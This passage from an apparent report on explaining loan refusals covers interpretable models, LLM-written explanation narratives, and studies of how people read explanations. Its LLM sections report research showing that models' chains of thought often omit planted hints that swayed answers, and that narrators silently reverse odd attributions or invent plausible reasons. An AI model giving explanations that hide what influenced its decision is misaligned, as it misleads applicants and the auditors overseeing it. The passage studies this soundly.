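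Accuracy can depend heavily on which interpretable method is used. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and a decision tree 0.932, not far behind XGBoost's 0.974. On another, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. A dataset's properties did little to predict which method would do best. The study did not include black boxes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by avoiding them, but it suggests that a lender should try several interpretable methods before concluding that none is good enough. Rudin's reporting rule would require roughly that, and it seems justified even if the stricter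 rule goes too far.

Kanziga and colleagues propose a compromise. A logistic regression makes a first estimate, and XGBoost then adds a correction that people can't easily follow. On the Taiwanese data this hybrid reached 0.776, as good as XGBoost alone. For each person, the researchers calculate how much of the result comes from the readable part:

**ρ = first estimate / (first estimate + size of the correction)**

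The paper calls a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9, which was true for only about 6% of people in each dataset. In East Africa, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to have a ρ below 0.7, where the correction matters most. People with at most primary education were 32 points more likely to be in this group than those with more schooling. If lending followed the same pattern, people who already have the least access to banks would get the worst explanations.

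But part of the gap may come from how the researchers define ρ. Suppose the first estimate of someone's default risk is 30% and the correction is 6 percentage points. Then ρ is 0.30/0.36, or 0.83. If the model predicts repayment instead, the first estimate is 70% and ρ is 0.70/0.76, or 0.92, so the same prediction now counts as "fully interpretable". The researchers acknowledge that ρ depends on which outcome the model predicts. In the East African data that outcome was having a bank account, so people who were unlikely to have one would tend to get a low ρ anyway.

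### Readable for whom?

Even a very accurate interpretable model may be readable only to specialists. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps in many additive models are so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows only simple shapes, each a single hill or valley on a map of two features. With 15 such maps, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs of features. Accuracy generally rose with the number of maps, so the trade-off between length and error also exists within interpretable models.

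Koike has in mind readers such as engineers who monitor a production line. A loan applicant who received 15 contour maps would probably not understand the decision any better. The small loan formula has a similar problem, since "your income figure must exceed your debt share by at least 10" requires people to subtract a percentage from an income in thousands of euros. An interpretable model still needs a plain-language explanation, and whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out.

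A simplified explanation is much easier to check when the model is a simple formula. A clerk with a one-line loan formula can confirm in a minute that an applicant's recent move and five accounts counted only in combination. With a black-box model, even thousands of runs might not confirm a general claim such as "a higher income never hurts". A lender can keep either kind of model secret, so applicants benefit only if someone with access to the model does the checking.

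## Explanations written by language models

A lender that refuses thousands of people a month cannot have a clerk write and check every letter, so some researchers propose having a large language model (LLM) write them. An LLM is a neural network that produces text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

A lender could use an LLM as a *narrator* that turns the output of a method such as SHAP into prose. The lender's own model has already made the decision, and anyone with the SHAP values can check the prose against them. A lender could also have the LLM read the application, recommend a refusal, and answer when the applicant asks why. In that case, there is no table of attributions to check the answer against.

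### From attributions to prose

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced a system called XAIstories. Most later narrators follow the same steps, though XAIstories itself did without the last one:

1. A program calculates the attributions for one decision and picks the largest.
2. It puts them into a prompt, the text that instructs the LLM. The prompt also describes the data, explains what SHAP values mean, lists the person's figures and sets rules for length and content.
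3. The LLM writes the narrative.
4. A separate check compares the narrative with the attributions.

The published example of a loan refusal shows why the check matters. The data table lists the applicant as renting, but the narrative describes him as living in his own house and calls his savings of less than 100 German marks "significant".

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used a second LLM to grade each narrative, so that a lender could withhold a bad one and show a graph instead. The grader agreed with human judgements of accuracy on 96% of 50 test narratives, but it was less reliable in use. It seems to have failed narratives that called a file "larger", because it had no figures for other files, and it failed a correct statement about a poisonous mushroom for no clear reason.

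Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave the LLM a smaller part in the check. The LLM only extracts what the narrative claims about each feature: its value, whether it helped or hurt, and its importance rank. An ordinary program then compares these claims with the SHAP table. In a test, this check caught all 60 narratives with deliberately scrambled attributions. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that the researchers had written themselves, seven of which did contain a mistake or an ambiguity.

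Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a check of this kind to compare five LLMs. One of their four datasets was the German credit data, from which they took 100 refused applicants. Each narrative had to explain the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct:

| Narrator | Value | Helped or hurt | Order |
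|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

Even at 98% accuracy, about 6% of letters would have at least one direction wrong, assuming three features per letter and independent errors. For GPT-4o mini, the figure would be 78%.

In 86% of the direction errors across all four datasets, the explanation presented a feature that had *helped* the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the credit data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a "critical" credit history all, oddly, counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. In the loan example, a debt share of 20% helped the applicant by 5 points compared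 with the reference person, but a weak narrator might easily write that spending a fifth of their income on debts had counted against them, and the applicant might then spend years paying off those debts.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately provoked this behaviour. They reversed the direction of every attribution before giving the table to the narrator, so that, for instance, scoring goals appeared to lower a football team's chance of an award. The narratives restored the original direction for 15 to 31% of features, depending on the LLM, when ordinary error would explain about 4%. This mistake is especially serious for an auditor, because a narrator that corrects an odd rule without saying so would hide a danger like the pneumonia model's rule about asthma.

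Some groups get less accurate narratives than others even if the LLM treats everyone alike. In data on employees, GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of having one to five years' experience in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the narratives got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Leaving out a person's sex does not remove errors that come from the experience figure. The two most expensive LLMs showed no such gaps. But a lender that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a small model, and the small models made the most mistakes.

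### "Your frequent moves suggest instability"

A narrative can pass every one of these checks and still make a false claim. With the first baseline from the SHAP example, the refused applicant's attributions are −10 for the address, −10 for the accounts, +5 for the debt share and −4 for income. A narrator might turn them into this:

> We refused your loan mainly because you have lived at your address for only 8 months and have 5 credit accounts. Your frequent moves suggest instability, and so many accounts can be a sign of financial strain. Your modest debts helped a little, while your income counted slightly against you.

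The values, directions and order in the letter are all correct. But the lender's file contains only one number about moving, the 8 months, and the applicant may have moved just once in thirty years. The formula contains nothing about instability either, and whoever set the 20-point penalty may have had another reason, or none. The letter gives the applicant reason to resent a claim the lender never made and to try to prove that they are settled, which would not change the score.

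The narrative also presents the move and the accounts as two separate faults, but that error comes from SHAP, which splits their joint penalty evenly between them.

Narrators add such reasons partly because researchers prompt them to. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompted for short suggestions of why each feature could have had its effect. They call these suggestions *assumptions* and note that nobody can check them against the SHAP table. Several of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed complained about such additions in XAIstories, and one said the narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

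LLMs can also add reasons of their own when they explain counterfactuals. In another test by Martens and colleagues, an image classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed its answer. The LLM explained that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That could be right, but the test showed only that the cloud affected the classification.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to catch bad assumptions by measuring how surprising a sentence is to a language model. The measure is called *perplexity*:

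**PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

A sentence's perplexity is higher when the language model gives its pieces lower probabilities, on average, after reading the ones before them. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers made 47 assumptions less reasonable by hand, perplexity fell for only five. But it did not rise consistently in the narratives based on reversed attributions, probably because the LLMs had found a sensible-sounding reason for whatever the table contained. "Frequent moves suggest instability" would pass this test easily, since people tend to write that about frequent moves.

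### Checking the draft against the lender's model

Automatic revision removes many of the simpler errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) gave the model that wrote each narrative a list of its errors and had it try again. In the best set-up, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 3 in 100. The same program found the errors and counted those that remained, so the total leaves out any mistake it could not detect. "Faithful" here means consistent with the SHAP table, so an invented history of frequent moves does not count as an error.

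Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, check the draft against the model that made the decision. Their method, FAX, splits a draft into separate claims, works out what each one predicts, and runs the model on altered data to see whether the prediction comes true. It keeps claims that survive, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or hedges the rest. Applied to the loan letter, it would look like this:

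| Claim in the draft | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 months counted against you | Change 8 months to 12 | Score rises to 56: keep |
| A recent move counts against people by itself | Keep 8 months, change 5 accounts to 3 | Score is 56, approval: remove |
| Your modest debts helped | Raise the debt share to the reference person's 25 | Score falls to 31: keep |
| Frequent moves suggest instability | None, as the formula has no such input | Leave out |

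The second test reveals the joint penalty, which checking against SHAP would not. But a person or program has to propose that test. The draft only implies that the move counts by itself, so a checker that looked for explicit claims would miss that claim.

Kim and colleagues tried FAX on three programs that play a survival game. A separate LLM read each explanation and used it to predict what the program would do in altered situations. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the best alternative, a dashboard of raw tool outputs. When the LLM that wrote the explanation reflected on its draft without running the program, 18% were right. We can infer little from these figures about the error rate of loan letters, because the game is much harder to explain than a scorecard and the 46% is the share of correct predictions, not of true sentences. The results do support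 testing a draft on the model rather than asking an LLM whether the draft seems right.

A lender with a small decision model may not need an LLM to explain its decisions. It can write one approved sentence for each feature and each important combination of features, and have a program insert the applicant's figures. An LLM is more useful when there are hundreds of possible combinations or when applicants want to ask questions.

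### When the language model makes the decision

Suppose the lender pastes the application into an LLM and asks whether to approve it. The LLM outputs "refuse", and the lender asks why. The network generates the reply as new text, based on the conversation so far. It can use internal results from processing the earlier text, but there is no guarantee that the reply reports them accurately. The LLM was also trained on many refusal letters, so it can generate a convincing one whatever led to this refusal.

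Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text can affect the decision, since the LLM uses it as input for the answer. The text may still leave out something that affected the decision.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported it. Manipulations of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

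The problem persisted in newer LLMs with special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised Claude's figure at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Chains of thought that left out the hint were also longer on average, so length is not evidence that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

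In a loan application, the equivalent of a planted hint would be a note in the file that reads "branch manager not keen". The LLM might refuse the loan because of the note, then write an explanation that cites the number of accounts and leaves out the note. These experiments show that LLMs sometimes leave out what influenced their answer, and that readers can't detect the omission from the text alone. Because the hints were planted, the percentages don't measure how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

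Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured the influence of facts that were already part of the question. They had another LLM change one fact at a time, such as a person's sex, and recorded how far the answers shifted. They also recorded how often the explanations implied that each fact had mattered. Faithfulness is then the correlation between the two lists:

**faithfulness = correlation (measured effect of each fact, effect implied by the explanations)**

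Suppose changing an applicant's income or debt share shifts the LLM's answers by 0.1, and changing the number of accounts or the first name shifts them by 0.3. The correlation between these effects and how often the explanations mention each fact is 0 if they always mention only income and accounts, and 1 if they always mention only accounts and the first name. On questions designed to reveal social bias, Matton and colleagues found explanations that cited people's behaviour and left out the influence of their identity. On medical questions, some explanations misstated which evidence had affected the answer.

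*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) is closer to lending because the LLMs made decisions from tables. It compared how important each LLM said the features were with how much less accurate its decisions became when each feature was removed. In one set of results for seven LLMs, the correlations ran from −0.20 to 0.66, and only the highest was statistically significant. This comparison can slightly understate how well the LLMs' rankings match their decisions, since a feature can sway decisions without making them more accurate.

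There is also evidence on the other side. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that an LLM's explanations do help an observer predict what it will do when the details of a case change. The paper also looks for the changes after which an explanation becomes highly misleading, using a *relative risk*:

**RR = P(misleading, if the feature changed) / P(misleading, if it did not)**

If explanations misled the observer in 12% of the cases where the number of accounts changed and in 6% of the others, RR would be 2. That would suggest that the LLM's explanations don't convey well how it uses that number. Some failures occur because an LLM gives different answers to the same case, which no explanation could predict, but the paper concludes that most failures have other causes.

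This fits with the experiments on hints. Explanations can be informative on average, and so useful to an auditor who reads a thousand of them and tests the patterns, while the letter one applicant receives may be misleading. A lender can do better by editing the applicant's file and running the LLM again, many times because its answers vary. If the LLM refuses the applicant in 18 of 20 runs on the original file, but in only 3 of 20 when the file lists three accounts, the lender can truthfully write that the number of accounts made a large difference. The same test with a different first name might show that the name affects the decision, which the lender may not want to disclose.

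### What researchers can trace

Another approach is to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculation using units that are easier to interpret, because each tends to be active only for one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. Researchers also call these units "features", but they are internal to the network, unlike inputs such as income. A group of features that work together is a *circuit*. For a given answer, the researchers drew a graph of the features that contributed to it, then tested the graph by suppressing some of those features in the original LLM to see whether the answer changed.

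Researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method is correct, and the description presumably came from the many texts that teach it, but Claude had not used it for this sum.

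By the researchers' own account, such traces cover only part of what happens:

- The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
- In a companion paper on the method, the imitating network produced the same output as the original in only about half of cases, so each graph needs correction terms that nobody can interpret.
- The graphs take for granted which earlier words the LLM draws on at each point, and do not explain why it draws on those.
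- Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A loan application is usually longer.

Better tools would improve on these figures, but even a complete trace would not work as the reason a lender sends to an applicant. Someone would have to choose which of its thousands of steps to report, with the same trade-offs as in any other summary. The names of the internal features are the researchers' interpretations. If the graph contained a feature labelled "financial trouble", the applicant would still need to know which entry in the file had activated it and whether a different entry would have changed the decision. The trace would also cover only one run on one wording of the application.

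Traces are more useful for catching a false explanation. If a trace shows that internal features related to nationality contribute strongly to refusals, a supervisor has good reason to change the nationality entry in many files and compare the results, whatever reasons the letters give.

### Conversation, adaptation and fluency

The best reason to use an LLM is that applicants can ask it questions, whereas the writer of a letter has to guess what they want to know. Meske and colleagues regard this exchange, along with adaptation to the reader, as a main difference between their "Explanatory AI" and ordinary explanation methods. The nursing staff in their study differed in training and language background. An applicant who reads German badly would gain a good deal from an explanation in Turkish or simpler German. There is also some evidence that prose helps lay readers. In a credit-scoring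 survey by Martens and colleagues, 83.8% of participants picked the right one-sentence summary of a decision after reading a narrative, compared with 33.8% after seeing a SHAP plot.

An LLM that has only the SHAP values can answer follow-up questions wrongly. Suppose the applicant asks, "Would I have got the loan with three accounts?" The SHAP value for the accounts is −10, so the LLM will reason that the score would rise from 36 to 46 and answer no. The right answer is yes, with a score of 56. To find this, the LLM has to run the lender's model with three accounts, which takes a fraction of a second. Martens and colleagues describe an earlier dialogue system, TalkToModel, that works in roughly this way. It matches each question to a suitable explanation method and reports the result.

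Making an explanation more fluent can make it less accurate in ways readers cannot see. When Zytek and colleagues added three handwritten examples to the narrator's prompt, its average style score rose from 2.5 to 3.7 out of 4, while accuracy fell from 4.0 to 3.1, though grading errors may explain some of the fall. In a study by He and Martens, adding a critic to make transitions smoother left the narratives worse at keeping the reasons in the right order on four of five datasets. In the survival game, an LLM working without special tools scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness, while the dashboard scored 0.26 for fluency but was slightly more faithful.

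Readers may well gain confidence from the prose anyway. In another survey by Martens and colleagues, 93.2% of lay participants' responses rated the narratives convincing, and about 80% agreed that the narratives increased their confidence that they understood the prediction. Only 39% of data scientists felt more confident when judging the narratives for their own use. This difference may be because the data scientists saw the SHAP values, which the lay participants did not, but it could also be due to their training.

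A lender that wants the benefits of conversation can limit what the LLM makes up by having a program calculate every figure and every "what if", giving the LLM only those results, and instructing it not to suggest why a feature might matter. If the applicant asks why recent movers with several accounts lose 20 points, the answer has to come from the people who set the penalty. If they left no record of their reasons, the system should tell the applicant so.

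## What people understand after reading an explanation

Most lay readers in Martens and colleagues' surveys felt more confident after reading a narrative written by a language model. Confidence is easy to measure, but it is only one of the outcomes that researchers look at when they test explanations on people:

| Outcome | How to test it on the refused loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Ask, "Do you understand why we refused you?" |
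| Prediction | Ask whether a neighbour with the same figures but three accounts would get the loan |
| Error detection | Leave two closed accounts in the file and see whether the applicant objects |
| Appropriate reliance | Show several decisions, some of them wrong, and see whether the applicant accepts the right ones and challenges the wrong ones |

An explanation can improve one outcome and worsen another, so the claim that explanations help people means little unless it specifies the outcome. Error detection is a poor measure by itself, because someone who objects to every decision will catch every mistake. A measure of appropriate reliance also counts the correct decisions that person wrongly challenges. Reliance differs from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. An applicant may distrust a lender and still accept a refusal because challenging it would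 take too long.

### Rating one's own understanding

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's tendency to overrate their own understanding. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, write out how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, presumably because people had noticed what they couldn't explain.

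*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) found the same illusion in non-technical readers of feature attributions. These readers saw explanations of single decisions and drew conclusions about the model in general. An employee who sees "address −10" on a refusal and then turns away the neighbour with three accounts would be making the same mistake. The readers rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

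People can also learn more than they feel they have. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng et al., 2019) tested explanations of a university admissions algorithm on people without technical expertise. Participants understood the algorithm better if they could see its inner workings or interact with the explanation, but seeing the inner workings did not make them feel they understood it better. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small et al., 2023) suggests that the amount of information may have overwhelmed them.

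Technical training does not guarantee that people will read an explanation correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that even data scientists misread plots of feature attributions.

### Spotting a wrong credit decision

For a lender, the most relevant experiment comes from *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and two academics. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five invented credit applications. Participants saw the applicant's data, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for every correct answer.

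The algorithm was a simple decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly approved one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three refusals were wrong, each for a different reason:

- *Wrong data*: the algorithm's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- *Too much weight on one feature*: the algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored other favourable data, including an income of £180,000.
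- *A missing feature*: the algorithm did not take into account an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation throughout. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from and the average for past applicants, but gave no information about how the algorithm used them. Another named only the features that the algorithm considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to the third. The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly, leaving out the group that saw only the features:

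| Decision | Data list | Features and data | Features, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Correct refusal | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92 | 95 | 93 |
| Refusal with too much weight on one feature | 77 | 71 | 59 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51 | 36 | 31 |

Participants who knew more about how the algorithm worked were less likely to notice that it performed badly. On the last two refusals, people who saw only the features also did worse than those with the data list, by 6 and 11 percentage points.

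The data-list group was right 82% of the time on average. Someone could have scored 80% without reading anything, by accepting the approval and challenging every refusal. Few of the group can have done this, because 94% of them accepted the correct refusal.

People who saw the rule as well as the data list had the worst results, but they were more confident. About 72% of the data-list group felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% of those who also saw the rule. The shares who thought they had enough information were 62% and 78%. A lender that relied on these ratings would therefore choose to show the rule.

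Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see how an algorithm decides check whether the decision followed the rule and stop asking whether the rule is sound. This is a hypothesis, since they did not design the experiment to find out why people made mistakes. In the loan example, an applicant who reads the rule for the joint penalty can confirm that 8 is less than 12 and 5 is more than 4, and may then accept the refusal without asking why moving house should matter.

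Some of the difference may instead have arisen because the data-list group could compare the applicant with the average past applicant on every item, while the other groups could do so at most for the features the algorithm considered. Without that comparison, an income of £280,000 may have stood out less. But this can't explain the effect of adding the rule, because the last two groups in the table saw explanations that differed only in the rule.

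Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants worked out a model's output more accurately when they could see inside the model and it had few features, but seeing inside it made them no better at correcting its mistakes. Belton and colleagues cite the study as evidence that extra information can make mistakes harder to spot.

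These results complicate the case for showing applicants the full rule, because seeing it may discourage them from objecting to it. A lender could add a sentence telling applicants that they can challenge the rule as well as the data, though the FCA experiment did not test this.

Participants also answered three questions about a correct refusal. About 85% of those who had seen the features could name the most important one, compared with 67% of the data-list group. Nearly everyone knew whether debt collection accounts counted for or against an applicant. But only 46% of the data-list group, and 34% of those who saw the rule, knew that the algorithm was for flagging high-risk applicants for manual review. Participants understood the system's role in the decision worst, and the EU's AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of that role.

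### Conclusions the explanation does not support

Readers also draw false conclusions when the model and the explanation are sound. Xuan and colleagues studied these errors in 200 UK participants, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about a home health system that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index. The researchers used two simple models and made sure every explanation was accurate, so any false conclusion came from the reader.

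Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change with two of the features, if the others stayed the same
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

After seeing each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, some participants saw a chart of feature importance and then read that a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The right answer was "impossible to infer", because the chart showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that "time at the address is very important to our model" can't tell from this whether a long stay helps.

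When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants were right with the map, 68% with the chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, participants did much worse. Counterfactuals had the best result, at 39%, and the other three explanations scored significantly lower. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%.

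People who drew a false conclusion were often more confident in their answer than people who recognised that they couldn't tell. The difference was statistically significant for the importance chart and the model itself.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also the most likely to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. Participants found the counterfactuals hard to understand and over-interpreted them least, which fits the conclusion. However, they found the model itself just as hard to understand, and they were not significantly better at seeing its limits than those of the chart or the map. Participants who understood more of what the explanations contained also did no worse on the open statements.

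The answer options may also have influenced the result. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer for every open statement and for no others. If people choose it when they are confused, a confusing explanation will raise their score on open statements and lower it on the rest. The experiment better supports the simpler conclusion that most lay readers infer more from an accurate explanation than it contains. Chromik and colleagues observed the same tendency with attributions.

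One remedy that Xuan and colleagues propose is to state the limits of an explanation explicitly, but they did not test whether this works.

### Which explanations people prefer

The poor result for counterfactuals is surprising, since their defenders recommend them as something people can use without understanding the model. Showing people only one counterfactual may be part of the problem. In an experiment that Xuan and colleagues summarise, Bove and colleagues found that people given several counterfactuals did better on tests of understanding and were more satisfied. This supports Wachter and colleagues' advice to offer more than one.

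People do seem to *like* counterfactuals when a lender has refused them. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested the theory, which goes back to Miller's review, that people prefer explanations that draw a contrast and name only a few causes. In 2022, they had 698 people in the United States read one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Each participant then ranked six explanations of the result:

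| Explanation | What the loan applicant might read |
|---|---|
| Complete | All the factors the lender considered |
| Counterfactual | "You would have got the loan with three accounts" |
| Contrast with another person | "Someone with the same figures but three accounts got the loan" |
| Contrast with the past | "Last year you had lived at your address for longer, and we approved you" |
| Similar case, full details | A description of another refused applicant with similar figures |
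| Similar case, main cause only | "We also refused someone else who had moved recently and had five accounts" |

Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for being sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy, which counts against the theory. In the loan scenario, however, they preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with another person, probably because a refused applicant has an obvious alternative outcome in mind.

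Ahn and Alikhani asked people which explanations they found understandable, but didn't test whether they had understood them. These rankings are therefore compatible with the low scores for counterfactuals in the health experiment, since an applicant can prefer a counterfactual to every other explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Layout can affect understanding too, but there is little evidence about which layouts are best. *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis, 2026) compared visual designs for explanations in two uses, business loans and checks on car insurance claims. Only three people ranked the designs for each use, and they often disagreed. For loans, one person ranked a counterfactual design first and another ranked it fourth. All six people already worked with such systems, so their preferences may differ from those of applicants.

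They generally liked short displays, whereas lay participants in the larger survey ranked complete explanations highest. Someone who reads explanations all day has more reason to want them brief, and the "complete" explanations in the survey were fairly short. The interviews behind the designs also showed that users may assume the whole outcome is positive if an unremarkable value appears in green, so the designs used neutral colours for such values.

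### Whether readers can recognise a false explanation

When participants gave reasons for their rankings, about a fifth mentioned particular features. Those in the loan scenario often said that employment or income was what mattered, and one wrote that being out of work was "the most critical problem" and that no other reason counted. They had no access to a model, so they were judging the explanations by what they already believed about lending.

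This measures how plausible an explanation is, so a letter that wrongly gave the loan applicant's income as the reason would score higher than one that gave the real reason.

Readers judge an explanation much better when they can check it against facts they have. In the FCA experiment, over 90% of participants in every group challenged the refusal that was based on a nonexistent debt collection account. They could see the applicant's true data, so they didn't need to know anything about credit scoring.

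If a claim about the model is false, readers usually have nothing to check it against. Lakkaraju and Bastani created explanations that concealed a model's unfairness to test whether people would believe the model was fair. Xuan and colleagues point out that readers of these explanations could not have discovered the bias even if they had understood every word. They add that people may trust an unfaithful explanation a great deal whether or not they understand it.

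A more direct test would send some refused applicants a letter giving the real reasons and others a letter giving plausible false ones, then ask both groups whether they believed it. This would be illegal with real refusals. Researchers could use invented refusals, but participants could not then check the letter against their own credit history.

### Predicting an algorithm from examples

People can sometimes predict what an algorithm will do without any explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 participants a social media feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how it worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher.

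The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

- *Available*: it follows a concept that people recognise.
- *Compact*: the concept is a single idea, not several unrelated ones.
- *Aligned*: the algorithm applies the concept much as the person would.

Participants predicted most accurately when an algorithm met all three conditions, and were close to random guessing when it failed one or more. The algorithm's technical complexity mattered much less. Participants could predict some algorithms that relied on large language models, but not some that only counted words. In the researchers' example, most people could guess whether a language model would classify a post as political without knowing how its billions of parameters work together.

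This finding suggests that complex models can also be predictable. The joint penalty in the loan formula takes one line of arithmetic, but its condition, "recently moved and has at least four accounts", is not a single everyday idea. Someone who saw only a list of approved and refused applicants might well miss it. They might more easily predict a far more complicated model that estimated whether an applicant would have enough money left at the end of the month, if its estimates agreed with common sense.

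The experiment does not show that people who have an explanation still need all three conditions. Its participants had to work out the concept from examples, whereas a loan applicant can read the rule about moves and accounts and apply it to a neighbour. People also see hundreds of ranked posts a day on social media but very few of a lender's decisions.

When people can usually predict an algorithm's decisions, they could easily miss the exceptions. If the end-of-month model also deducted points from people with foreign names, most applicants would still predict most decisions correctly. A refused applicant with a foreign name would probably conclude that they couldn't afford the loan.

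### Trusting a method without understanding it

Some people are content not to understand a method. The evidence comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. The usual "greedy" method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives every voter an equal amount of virtual money and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. This tends to help smaller groups get some of what they want.

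In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), which compared explanations of the two methods, people found the greedy method easier to understand but considered Equal Shares fairer. Of the participants who read how the methods work, 87% said they understood the greedy method well, but only 49% said this about Equal Shares. Another group saw how the results benefited different voters. After this explanation, their fairness rating for Equal Shares rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and their rating for the greedy method rose from negative to slightly positive. Understanding the greedy method made people trust it more but left its fairness rating about the same.

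In the Swiss city of Winterthur, 38 residents used a version of Equal Shares to distribute 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 cultural projects (Yang and Scheurer, 2025, *Komitee Equal Shares*). Of the 32 who answered a survey, one wrote that they had not quite understood the method but were glad that everything had somehow counted. Another was relieved not to have to do everything "right and fairly" on their own.

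Yang and Scheurer suggest that trust in a principle of balance can matter as much as detailed understanding. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of individual comments, and they did not measure trust separately among people who had failed to understand the method. One of the two researchers had also helped design the process, and the other had helped organise it. Some residents complained that they could not follow the results. One said that members who didn't realise that small projects needed fewer points had sometimes distributed their points arbitrarily. This lack of understanding may have affected the outcome.

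The residents also had good reasons for trust that a loan applicant lacks. They had chosen the criteria together and discussed the projects in groups, and nearly 94% were satisfied with their opportunities to take part. They were also not being judged personally. A refused applicant has had no say in the lender's formula and has more to lose from misplaced trust. An applicant who assumes that the lender has taken everything into account won't look for the two closed accounts.

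### How far the results apply to real applicants

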